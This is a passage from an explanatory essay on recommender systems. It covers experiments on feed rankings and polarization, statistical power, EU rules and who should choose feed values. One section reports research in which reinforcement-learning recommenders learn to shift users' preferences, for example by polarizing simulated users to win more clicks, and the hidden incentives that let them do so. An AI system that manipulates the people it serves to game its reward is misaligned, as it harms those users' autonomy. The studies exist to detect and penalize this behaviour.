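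Other experiments point in the same direction. In an earlier study by Ro'ee Levy, people who subscribed to news outlets from the opposing side on Facebook became less polarized by about one point. That figure is only roughly comparable to the 2.1 points Piccardi and colleagues found, because they measured only warmth toward the other party, not the difference in warmth toward the two parties.

The team tested ten main outcomes and reports no correction for multiple comparisons. If ten independent outcomes are all unaffected, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides the threshold by ten, to 0.005. The published estimates imply a p-value of about 0.02 for polarization, which is above that threshold.

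That correction may be too strict, because four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarization and the estimates for all five were negative. Still, if we treat the ten outcomes equally, the drop in polarization is promising but not established.

#### Worse experiences and no change in well-being

The rankings also lowered an index of users' experiences by 0.038 SD. The index is based on users' answers about whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. The p-value is about 0.002, so this result passes the stricter test and has stronger statistical evidence behind it than the polarization result.

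The table shows the results for each arm. A dagger marks estimates that are significant at the 5% level without any correction.

| Arm | Polarization (SD) | Experiences (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
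| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings account for most of the drop in experiences. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that surprising posts can be unpleasant, and that posts from unfamiliar accounts may displace ones people value. The last explanation fits poorly with the Diverse Approval ranking, which also replaced posts with ones from unfamiliar accounts but left experiences almost unchanged. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team adds that it never really went through repeated rounds of testing the rankings with users and improving them, as a company would.

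Well-being did not change. The estimated effect was −0.003 SD, with a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.03, so a sizable effect in either direction is unlikely. The study also found no effect on news knowledge, but that estimate was much less precise, with an interval of about −0.11 to 0.07. The knowledge test had only five headlines per survey, some of which the researchers had altered to be false. Even Add News, which was designed to inform people, did not improve their scores.

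The rankings had no significant effect on empathy with the other party or support for partisan violence. Trust in people in general, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

#### Time on the platforms

The paper's title claims less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". Time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, but rose by about 11% on X. Total time across the three fell by 0.19 minutes a day, significant only at the 10% level. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford objects that engagement dropped on two of the three platforms. The objection is fair, although both drops are smaller than the 20% drop that a chronological feed caused on Facebook.

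The increase on X is the most surprising result because it suggests X could reduce polarization and gain activity at once. The researchers say they do not know why X differed. The increase disappeared when they excluded everyone who, before the experiment, had used X for more than five minutes a week, so it came from people who already used X fairly regularly.

The pooled figures for all five arms also look odd. They match the supplement's separate results for the two Uprank arms to within 0.001 minutes a day on every platform. That is hard to reconcile with the result for Diverse Approval, which cut time on X by half a minute a day. A simple average of the five arms gives a rise of 0.13 minutes on X, well below the reported 0.32. The pooled figures may therefore describe the two Uprank arms better than all five.

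#### How many people stayed

Forty-five percent of the people who installed the extension either removed it within a week or never completed the first survey. The survey just before the election received 5,700 responses, and the last one, in January, received 3,739. The team had hoped for up to 12,000. About 53% of the final sample answered at least one of the later surveys, so the attitude results come from roughly 5,000 people.

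People dropped out at similar rates in every arm, which makes the comparison between them more reliable. The results also hardly changed when the team required people to keep the extension for two days or two weeks instead of one. But people who keep the extension for months may react differently from those who delete it the same day.

The attitude results also cover less time than the experiment's six months. By the January survey, people had used the new rankings for three to four months. Most of the later responses came from the survey before the election, when three of the five rankings had run for about a month on X and Reddit and for one or two weeks on Facebook.

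### How many people does it take to detect 0.027 SD?

Suppose researchers survey two equal groups once, after the experiment. They use the usual 5% threshold and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of d standard deviations. The number of people they need is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the sample.

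| True effect (SD) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.027 | 21,500 |

Even the 2020 experiments were small for detecting an effect of 0.027 SD, the size found in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. A simple comparison of 10,000 people with 10,000 others would detect such an effect only about half the time. The *Nature* study had about 5,000 people in total. If they were split into two equal groups, a simple comparison could reliably detect an effect of about 0.08 SD, three times as large. The null results for polarization are therefore evidence against large effects of those feeds, but the experiments could easily have missed an effect of 0.027 SD.

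#### Why repeated surveys help

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had far fewer than 21,500 people per group, but it surveyed them more than once. People differ widely in how they feel about the other party, and most of those differences last for years. Subtracting each person's first answer from a later one removes most of this variation.

If the two answers have a correlation of 0.9 (an invented figure), the variance of the change is 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 times the variance of a single answer. The required sample shrinks in proportion, from 21,500 to 4,300 per group.

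The standard error measures the uncertainty of an estimate, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. With about 5,000 people and only one survey, the standard error for polarization would have been around 0.03 SD, larger than the effect itself. The actual standard error was 0.012 SD.

#### Why the team combined the arms

Each arm's estimate had a standard error of at least 0.017 SD, so it had to reach about 0.033 SD to be statistically significant, which is more than the average effect of all five arms. If every ranking truly lowered polarization by 0.027 SD, some estimates would miss that threshold, and any that reached it would overstate the effect.

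The two arms that passed were Add News and the one that also moved toxic posts down. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the rankings statistically, so a platform should not conclude that adding news works and Diverse Approval does not.

The pooled result is an average across five rankings, so it doesn't exactly describe any one of them. It tests the broader question of whether rankings that informed researchers design for this purpose tend to reduce polarization at all. Because the effect was small, that was the only question the experiment could answer with much confidence.

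### Hiding toxic posts

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on mental health, in which a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. The extension hid anything that a classifier predicted at least a third of people would call toxic. One control group kept its normal feed. In a second, the extension hid a similar amount of content at random, in case the gaps in the feed had an effect themselves.

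Symptoms of anxiety and depression, measured with two standard clinical questionnaires, rose by 0.15 SD (p = 0.003) among people given a less toxic feed. The share of people above the cutoff for moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect. The results were similar during the 2024 election campaign and in the summer of 2025, and symptoms were still higher at a follow-up after twelve weeks.

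The researchers' explanation is that toxic posts are often part of people's social lives. Someone can learn from a cousin's angry post what the family is arguing about, and may feel left out without it. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and the harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers than from celebrities or organizations. The harm was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for X, but only 0.01 for Reddit, where people gather around topics. People also rated themselves less favorably compared with others, perhaps because they saw fewer people behaving badly.

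These numbers warrant caution, partly because the main analysis includes only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled. With a standard error of 0.05 SD, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.14 SD or more, so a smaller true effect would have reached significance only if chance had exaggerated it. The evidence on loneliness comes from fewer people because the researchers added those questions after most of the first wave was over.

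The effect is also large compared with that of leaving a platform altogether. In one earlier experiment, quitting Facebook for four weeks improved people's well-being by 0.09 SD. It would be strange if hiding some posts harmed people more than quitting helped them, though the two studies took place years apart and used different measures.

In the most direct check, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, moving toxic posts down had no detectable effect on well-being, with an interval of about −0.05 to 0.06 SD. That is hard to reconcile with a decline of 0.15 SD, even though the survey asked about good moods rather than clinical symptoms. Perhaps moving posts down disrupts people's social lives less than hiding them does. Facebook had also found that its "meaningful social interactions" ranking change had no effect on general well-being.

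Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues do not argue against moderation, because hate speech also harms people who never see it in their feeds. They suggest labeling toxic posts so that users can decide whether to look, or moderating posts from friends more lightly than posts from influencers. Neither idea has been tested in an experiment of this kind. A company that hides toxic posts should measure loneliness as well as complaints, because complaints would not capture users who miss a relative's angry posts.

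### Phones, friends and the people who write posts

The extensions worked only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media mainly on phones. To qualify for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. They still saw the platforms' usual rankings everywhere else, which probably made the measured effects smaller. Meta's 2020 experiments avoided this problem because the company changed the feeds itself.

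Neither kind of experiment measures what would happen if everyone's feed changed, because participants' friends still had ordinary feeds and shared what they found there. Stray and colleagues cite research in which less polarized people later shared less polarizing posts, so a change across a whole platform might reinforce itself.

Writers also had no reason to adapt to rankings that affected about 7,000 people. If a platform adopted one of these rankings, politicians and publishers would respond, as European parties say they did after Facebook's change in 2018. The team expects their response to increase the benefits, because constructive posts would gain a larger audience.

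A ranking that works on posts written for a different algorithm may work less well once people write for it, though this is less certain than the argument about phones. The team dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly measured comment length. On a real platform, professional writers would quickly find a flaw like that, and the feed might fill up with long posts rather than thoughtful ones.

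The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team also calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent and "potentially compounding". A platform could keep the new ranking in place, but the last survey of attitudes took place after three to four months, and nobody has measured whether the effect grows or fades over years. The experiments involved only Americans, mostly during an election. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, whom Beckwith quotes, warn that findings from Facebook may not apply to TikTok, and that X has changed in four years.

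Larger browser experiments would be expensive. The team contacted more than 250,000 people to get its final sample, spent over $400,000 on recruitment and used up most of the participants that American market research firms could supply for several weeks. Several of its members are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for Bluesky and related apps, which could reach people on their phones and give writers a reason to adapt to its rankings. But its users will have chosen it, so the team would still need to assign rankings at random to measure their effect on attitudes.

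## Can a recommender change the preferences it is meant to serve?

In the experiments on attitudes, researchers chose a ranking and measured how it changed people. A recommender could also learn to change its users without anyone intending it, if the changed users click more. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, popularized this worry in a 2019 book on the control of AI. Ashton and Franklin (2022) paraphrase it in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, writing that a system can predict its users better if it makes them more predictable.

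A preference shift is a change that recommendations cause in what a user wants. It can be welcome, as when a music service gradually gets somebody to enjoy jazz, or unwelcome, as when a video site gradually turns somebody into a conspiracy theorist. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), such changes can reinforce themselves, because what people do affects what they like as well as the other way around.

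### Looking four clicks ahead

Suppose a user clicks on items of type A half the time, however often the system shows them. The user rarely clicks on type B at first, but each showing makes B more appealing.

| | 1st showing | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Always B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

A system that counts only the next click shows A, because 0.5 is more than 0.2. A system that adds up expected clicks over four showings shows B, because B's total is 2.1 and A's is 2.0. If each showing counts 10% less than the one before, A scores higher, with 1.72 to B's 1.70. But if the user's interest in B stays at 0.9, B gets 7.5 expected clicks over ten showings, compared with 5.0 for A.

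Engineers can train the system by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and learns which ones lead to the most total reward. It only has to learn that showing B early goes with more clicks later, and it doesn't need any concept of persuasion to do that.

The one-step system carries some of the same risk. If it happens to show B twice, the next showing of B is worth 0.6, and from then on it chooses B too. Replacing clicks with survey answers doesn't remove the problem. If the numbers were probabilities that the user reports being satisfied, the totals would be the same, because the user already has the new taste when answering the fourth survey.

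### When a short-sighted system acts as if it planned ahead

A company might therefore train its system on immediate reactions only. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that this can fail. A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better, but also by driving away users who are hard to predict or by changing the interests of those who stay. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to do this hidden if the training method keeps the system from learning to exploit it. A seemingly harmless change in the training can then lead the system to exploit it.

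Their simplest test for this uses a system that either cooperates or defects at each step. Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point. A system trained only on immediate reward should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with duplicates of the best 20%. Large populations trained this way often learned to cooperate, because copies that happened to cooperate earned higher rewards later and the outer loop duplicated them.

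The same thing happened in a toy news recommender, where seeing an article always increases a user's interest in similar ones. With the outer loop, the system's predictions improved faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the copies through different environments so that no copy would benefit from its own earlier actions. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

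### Simulated users who became more partisan

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies a recommender that plans ahead. Under its definition, a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations could not affect preferences. This definition applies whether the recommender shifts a user's preferences towards jazz or towards conspiracy theories.

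In their simulation, each user receives 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other kinds. Every article from the opposing side makes the user more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a 75% chance.

The system learned a strategy with three stages. For left-wing users, it began with centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the type of user. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked, since changing their preferences would not have gained it more clicks. It also used the strategy on types of users that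 had not appeared in training.

A much cruder policy, which picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever had done best, earned about as many clicks. The system therefore gained little by polarizing people, yet it kept learning to do so when it was retrained. A designer can't assume that a system will leave preferences alone just because changing them brings little gain.

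The strategy works only because Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed their simulated users to become more partisan when shown articles from the other side. They cite evidence for this effect, but Ro'ee Levy's experiment with opposing news outlets on Facebook suggested the opposite. With real users, the system might learn a different strategy or find no effect worth exploiting.

Results also depend on how the simulated society works. In one toy model, recommenders that maximized engagement generally led to worse outcomes than aligned ones, but not always. Competition between recommenders generally left that society better off than engagement maximizers alone or no recommendations.

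### Penalizing shifts away from a safe baseline

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing a recommender before release to see how it would change users' preferences. The company would train a model on past recommendations and users' choices to predict how preferences change. It would then use the model to simulate those changes under the new recommender and compare them with changes it considers safe.

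The researchers use two safe baselines: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. The system then trains on the sum of three scores for each item the user picks. These are the item's value under the user's preferences at that moment and under each of the two baselines.

Adding just the first baseline changes the result of the worked example. B earns 2.1 by the user's changing tastes but only 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 by the original ones, for a total of 2.9. A earns 2.0 by each, for a total of 4.0, so the system goes back to showing A. It would show A even if B were jazz and the user would have been delighted to discover it.

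The table shows the results with simulated users. These users choose less randomly when their tastes fall in certain regions, which makes them easier to serve.

| Training | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Many steps ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
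| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Many steps ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, planning ahead produced the most engagement (first column of numbers). It also concentrated users' tastes in one region and left them with items they would not have valued before. The one-step system had a similar but weaker effect.

The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement under long-horizon training fell about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, though Facebook's managers hesitated over much smaller losses.

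These figures assume that the designer knows exactly how users' preferences change. When Carroll and colleagues had to learn this from simulated interaction histories, the penalized system still scored far better than the unpenalized one (15.52 to 3.36). However, the unpenalized system's estimated score under the learned model was 7.17, more than twice its true score. A company relying on such a model would still have picked the penalized system, but it would have underestimated the harm of the unpenalized one. The researchers also chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and they do not know whether the method would work on real people.

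Ashton and Franklin like penalizing the wrong kind of shift but object to using random videos as the baseline. This baseline does not distinguish shifts that users welcome from those they don't. It is also a strange model of life without a recommender, since people would search, subscribe and ask their friends.

### Which version of the user counts?

Any penalty has to treat some of a person's preferences as more authoritative than others. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with Bob, who would rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates each further showing at +100. If a system scores every showing by what Bob thinks at the time, converting him gives a positive total from the third showing on (−100 + 100 + 100 = 100). Reinforcement learning on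 clicks works in much the same way, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him. But if he were already a believer when he first used the system, a system following the same rule would keep him one, and would even pull him back if he later changed his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it, so a system that followed his original ambition would make him miserable.

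The researchers compare eight possible rules and find a serious problem with each.

| Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewards moving people toward tastes that are easier to satisfy |
| The user at the end | Counts any manipulation as a success if it works |
| The user at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the later person unhappy |
| The user as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that, and can still allow bad influence |
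| The user at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| The user at the next step only | Still rewards clickbait |
| One version that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
| Every possible version, none of which may prefer having no system | Often permits only doing nothing |

Vendrov and Nixon's "extrapolated volition" belongs in the second-to-last row, and so does the reflective self in the two-selves model.

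Shortening the planning horizon doesn't fully solve the problem. A system that plans only a few steps ahead can't carry out a manipulation that takes more steps, but it also can't account for the trust it will later lose by showing clickbait. That loss of trust was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues extend their argument to chatbots trained on human approval, and doubt that any general solution exists. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when a person changes.

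Ashton and Franklin would ask the user, because people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, and one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. A recommender could describe how it expects a series of videos to affect someone's tastes and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn audiences in advance. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether that is right.

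This handles the jazz example better than any fixed baseline, because the user can agree to the change. It is also much harder to do, because the system would have to predict the effect of each recommendation accurately enough to describe it. Researchers have so far tried this kind of prediction mainly with simulated users. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a system could start changing people's preferences about their preferences. They think such preferences are more stable than ordinary tastes, which would make changing them slower but not impossible.

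### What happened with real people

Nobody has run an experiment in which a recommender learns over months to change real users' preferences to get more clicks. Such an experiment would be hard to justify ethically. The available studies test separate parts of the concern that recommenders could do this.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how far slanted recommendations move political opinions. In four experiments, 8,883 people used a site resembling YouTube, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. Slanted lists had three videos from the same side as the one just watched and one from the other side, while balanced lists had two from each.

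People watched more of whatever the site offered. With the slanted version, the share of liberal videos was 6 percentage points higher among liberals' choices and 12 points lower among conservatives' choices. Most effects on attitudes were not statistically significant, and the exceptions were small shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a policy scale from 0 to 1. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so much larger effects would probably have shown up.

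The videos themselves could persuade people. Among moderates, the estimated effects of starting with a liberal rather than a conservative video were two or three times the smallest effect of the recommendations that the researchers could reliably detect. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people to fixed video sequences, some of which grew steadily more extreme, and again found only limited effects.

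Participants watched for about 23 minutes on average. That is long for a persuasion experiment, but a heavy user may watch more than that every day for years. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small, vulnerable groups. They also measured opinions on two well-known issues, which may be harder to change than tastes in music or cooking videos.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025) examines what people read rather than what they think. The researchers showed 1,534 Americans lists of ten news articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. Each person clicked on one article per list and could then say they would "like" or share it. These responses changed the order in which later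 participants saw the articles.

In the neutral version, everyone's clicks counted equally and likes did not affect the ranking. In the other version, people on the left, center and right had separate rankings, and an article that someone clicked and liked or shared gained 101 points instead of 1. Left- and right-leaning participants in this version clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrists' choices did not change significantly.

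An earlier experiment with 432 people helps explain the result. About half of the people with strong views would share or like an article they had opened, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else. The articles they favored therefore rose in the ranking, and moderate readers on the same side clicked on those articles partly because they were near the top.

This can happen without any change in preferences. Each participant used only one list per topic, so the difference came from the order of the articles, not repeated exposure. A company that saw the same pattern in its logs could easily conclude that its readers had become more extreme. The evidence for the pattern has some gaps, because D'Ignazi and colleagues had only three independent lists for each topic and version, and they tested separate rankings and extra points for likes only in combination. In their simulations, the separate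 rankings had the stronger effect on polarization.

The 2026 *Nature* experiment on X comes closest to showing a lasting preference shift, because the algorithmic feed changed which accounts people followed. But following an account only partly reflects taste, since people can't follow accounts they have never seen. The experiment also doesn't show that X's system learned to cause this change because it increased clicks.

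### How far ahead do deployed systems plan?

Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that reinforcement learning had improved real recommenders at YouTube and Meta. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, a 2026 paper from the image-sharing service Pinterest, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues write that reinforcement learning is still difficult to run. It needs large amounts of data, has to choose among an enormous number of items, and depends on rewards that may suit a home feed but not a search page.

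Pinterest instead looks for early signs that people will come back. Wang and colleagues studied people who had been active at most one day a week for two weeks, looking for behavior that preceded a rise to at least three days a week over the next two. About 4% made that change. People who saved images or explored from one image to related ones were more likely to make it. Those who skimmed many subjects were less likely to, after adjusting for how much they had seen.

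The ranking then credits a recommendation for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, with more credit for those that come sooner. Pinterest uses this approach in its home feed, related images, search and notifications. Another Pinterest ranking, described in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), is trained on whether people return to saved images within one or seven days. In a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, clicks on saved images that people came back to rose by 0.95% to 1.42%.

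These horizons are probably much shorter than the time it takes to change someone's politics. If 23 minutes of slanted videos hardly affect opinions, a system that optimizes only to the end of a session has little to gain from shifting them. But tastes may change faster than politics, and other companies' systems may optimize over longer horizons than Pinterest's.

Companies also use longer-term results to choose between versions of their systems. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Huawei that uses a short test to estimate a change's long-term effect and how much value users will bring before they leave. This selection resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Even if a ranking model optimizes only for the next click, the company might keep the version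 that happens to make users' tastes more profitable.

A company could check whether a new recommender changes people's preferences by occasionally showing the same random selection of items to its users and to a holdout group without the new system. If the two groups chose differently, the new system would have changed what its users want, and the company could ask them whether they were glad of the change.

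## Who should choose the values, and what would make platforms adopt them?

If a company found that its recommender had changed what people want, and that only some of them welcomed the change, someone would still have to decide what to do. Companies now make nearly all such decisions, but users, governments, panels of affected people and independent feed providers could each take over some of them.

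### Five possible choosers

Companies have the data and can act on it quickly. Without waiting for a law, YouTube demoted videos claiming that the Earth is flat, even though some viewers were satisfied with them. But companies also answer to investors. Moehring and colleagues write that product teams are rewarded for short-term gains in use, and that financial markets favor companies that can deliver large audiences to advertisers.

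Individual users know their own aims best, and a choice that affects only the person who makes it needs little justification. TikTok's "not interested" button is supposed to offer such a choice. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the European Commission's preliminary view is that pressing the button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to what users ask for. Users may find it hard to tell whether a control works. Stray and colleagues' 2022 synthesis cites research in which fake controls made people more satisfied, and other research in which people did not notice even large effects of real ones. Few people use the controls, and one person's settings don't protect other people whom a post might harm.

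Voters can replace elected governments, and those governments can protect people who never open the app. But governments disagree about what needs protecting. Florida and Texas passed laws to stop platforms from disfavoring certain posts and accounts, while EU law requires the largest platforms to reduce risks such as the spread of disinformation. Governments also have an interest in what people read about them.

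Panels let the people affected work out the rules themselves. Lee and colleagues (2019) tried this with a nonprofit that matches donated food with charities and finds volunteers to deliver it. Donors, volunteers, charities and the nonprofit's staff each helped build a model of their own priorities, such as how to weigh a shorter drive against greater need. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by giving recipients more points for higher places.

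Suppose three models rank charity A first, B second and C third, and two rank B first, C second and A third. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. B wins although most models ranked A first, because none ranked B last. Lee and colleagues found that the process made the distribution of food fairer and that participants felt their models represented their beliefs.

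The participants shared a purpose and knew the service well, which is not true of a platform's billions of users. Moehring and colleagues suggest that small groups of users could deliberate intensively and platforms could apply the results to everyone. A commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's essay objected that a model would have to predict such considered judgments for nearly every post and might do so badly, and that people asked to deliberate might remove all the "unvirtuous fun" that others came for.

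Independent providers can compete to offer feeds based on different values. On the social network Bluesky, anyone can run a server that selects and orders posts. The app gets a list of posts from that server and displays them in that order, so users can change feeds without losing the accounts they follow. MySky, the feed by Stray and DiResta, uses this system. But a provider needs money and access to the platform's posts. It can also just as easily offer a feed full of hostility to people who want one.

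The last option gives users the most freedom, but it still needs a default. Most people never change their settings, so whoever sets the default chooses for them. It therefore seems reasonable to let users and their chosen providers decide matters of taste, and to subject the default to outside rules, especially where it affects children or people who don't use the platform.

### Is it paternalistic to reduce polarization?

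People may not want a ranking designed to change their attitudes, such as by making them feel warmer toward the other party. Foundation for Freedom Online, a campaign group, makes a similar charge in *Knight-Georgetown Institute Aims to 'Reshape Information Environment' With Litigation, Legislation*. It says the institute is part of a network that wants to "reassert centralized influence over public attitudes". The charge fits the institute's proposals poorly, because they concern what users want in the long term. It fits the Prosocial Ranking Challenge better, because four of its five rankings were meant to reduce polarization.

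Some hostility is also justified. A person who believes that a party threatens democracy has a reason to feel cold toward it, and a feeling thermometer cannot distinguish that reason from prejudice. In their report on the experiment, Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence linking affective polarization to undemocratic norms or political violence. If the link is weak, the case for reducing polarization is weaker too.

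Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it or enforce consensus. They draw on conflict resolution practice and on agonistic theories of democracy, which treat struggle between opponents as a normal part of politics. They therefore measured hostility, empathy and support for violence rather than whether people came to agree about policy.

This answers the objection that they want everybody to think alike, but it doesn't settle who decides which conflicts are constructive. One of their rankings demoted posts that expressed moral outrage or alienation. Vendrov and Nixon warned in 2019 that a partly aligned system might suppress warranted anger, for example at a genocide or the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. It could also suppress political positions that tend to upset people. Volunteers in an experiment can uninstall the extension, but a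 platform's users may not be able to avoid its default ranking. Before making such a ranking the default, a platform should at least check what it does to posts that criticize people in power.

The same methods can serve the opposite purpose. Reversing the sign of one weight turns a formula that lowers hostile posts into one that raises them, and the experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues moved people's feelings in both directions. Vendrov and Nixon also warned that an organization could use finer control over recommendations to bury criticism of itself. Publishing the weights would expose a reversed sign, but outsiders would also need to test the classifier to find out whether it had learned to label criticism of the company as toxic.

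### Is research or profit the obstacle?

Vendrov and Nixon asked why companies had not already aligned their recommenders. They considered three explanations: aligned systems might not be worth much money, aligning them might be extremely difficult, or the research might be a public good, which each company would rather have others pay for. They favored a combination of the last two.

They compared aligned recommenders with image recognition. Google did not invent or fund AlexNet, the neural network behind a breakthrough in that field, but it invested heavily afterward. They expected money and talent to pour into aligned recommenders in the same way once there was enough evidence that they were practical and profitable. They also thought that companies would adopt a well-validated measure of user value even if it somewhat reduced short-term growth. They estimated a chance of about 30% that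 their model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis.

Moehring and colleagues reached a different conclusion six years later. They accept that technical barriers remain, but say better designs are largely absent from the market because designers' incentives conflict with the interests of users and society.

Companies' actions since 2019 support Vendrov and Nixon's argument in cases where a change pays for itself. Meta's survey-based ranking of Reels and Facebook's cut to the weight of the angry emoji both improved what people saw without making them less active. These changes mostly needed better measurement.

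Research has had less influence when a change would lower a metric the company values. Zuckerberg, for example, would not accept a material loss of "meaningful social interactions" to reduce harmful reshares. Nobody has produced the robust measure of user value that Vendrov and Nixon had in mind, so companies could not yet have adopted or rejected it. The reshare case is the closest test so far, and its result is evidence against Vendrov and Nixon's view.

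Stray and colleagues conclude from the rise in time spent on X during the Prosocial Ranking Challenge that companies may also be missing changes that would cost them nothing. That is a reason to run more experiments, though experiments won't help with changes that do lose money.

Competition makes costly changes even harder. If one platform limits teenagers' time, they may spend that time on a rival platform, so a company might accept an industry-wide rule that it would not adopt alone. Meta's August 2026 settlement with US states reflects this problem. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), the default limit for users under 18 is two hours a day, but it drops to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps. Meta would also pay more if they joined. Its chief legal officer said that success depended on all other platforms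 following Meta's lead.

### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act is the most developed law on recommender systems. Four of its articles matter most here.

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 27 | Disclose the main parameters of the recommender system in the terms of service |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks, including those from the recommender's design |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
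| 38 | Offer at least one option for each recommender that does not use profiling |

The last three apply only to the largest services, which for platforms means more than 45 million users in the EU. These platforms must also undergo independent audits.

The Article 27 disclosures that Moehring and colleagues reviewed in March 2025 revealed little. Most listed the signals a system used but not their relative importance. Only TikTok and Snap gave any information about weights, and both said that engagement counted most. No company disclosed which metrics it used to judge its recommender or the team that built it.

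Platforms have complied with Article 38 by offering chronological or other non-personalized feeds, which are often hard to find and little used. Moehring and colleagues think such rules can backfire, because a company can point to users who switch back as proof that they prefer engagement ranking. A feed ranked by predictions of each person's survey answers might serve users better, but it would probably count as profiling and so could not be the required alternative.

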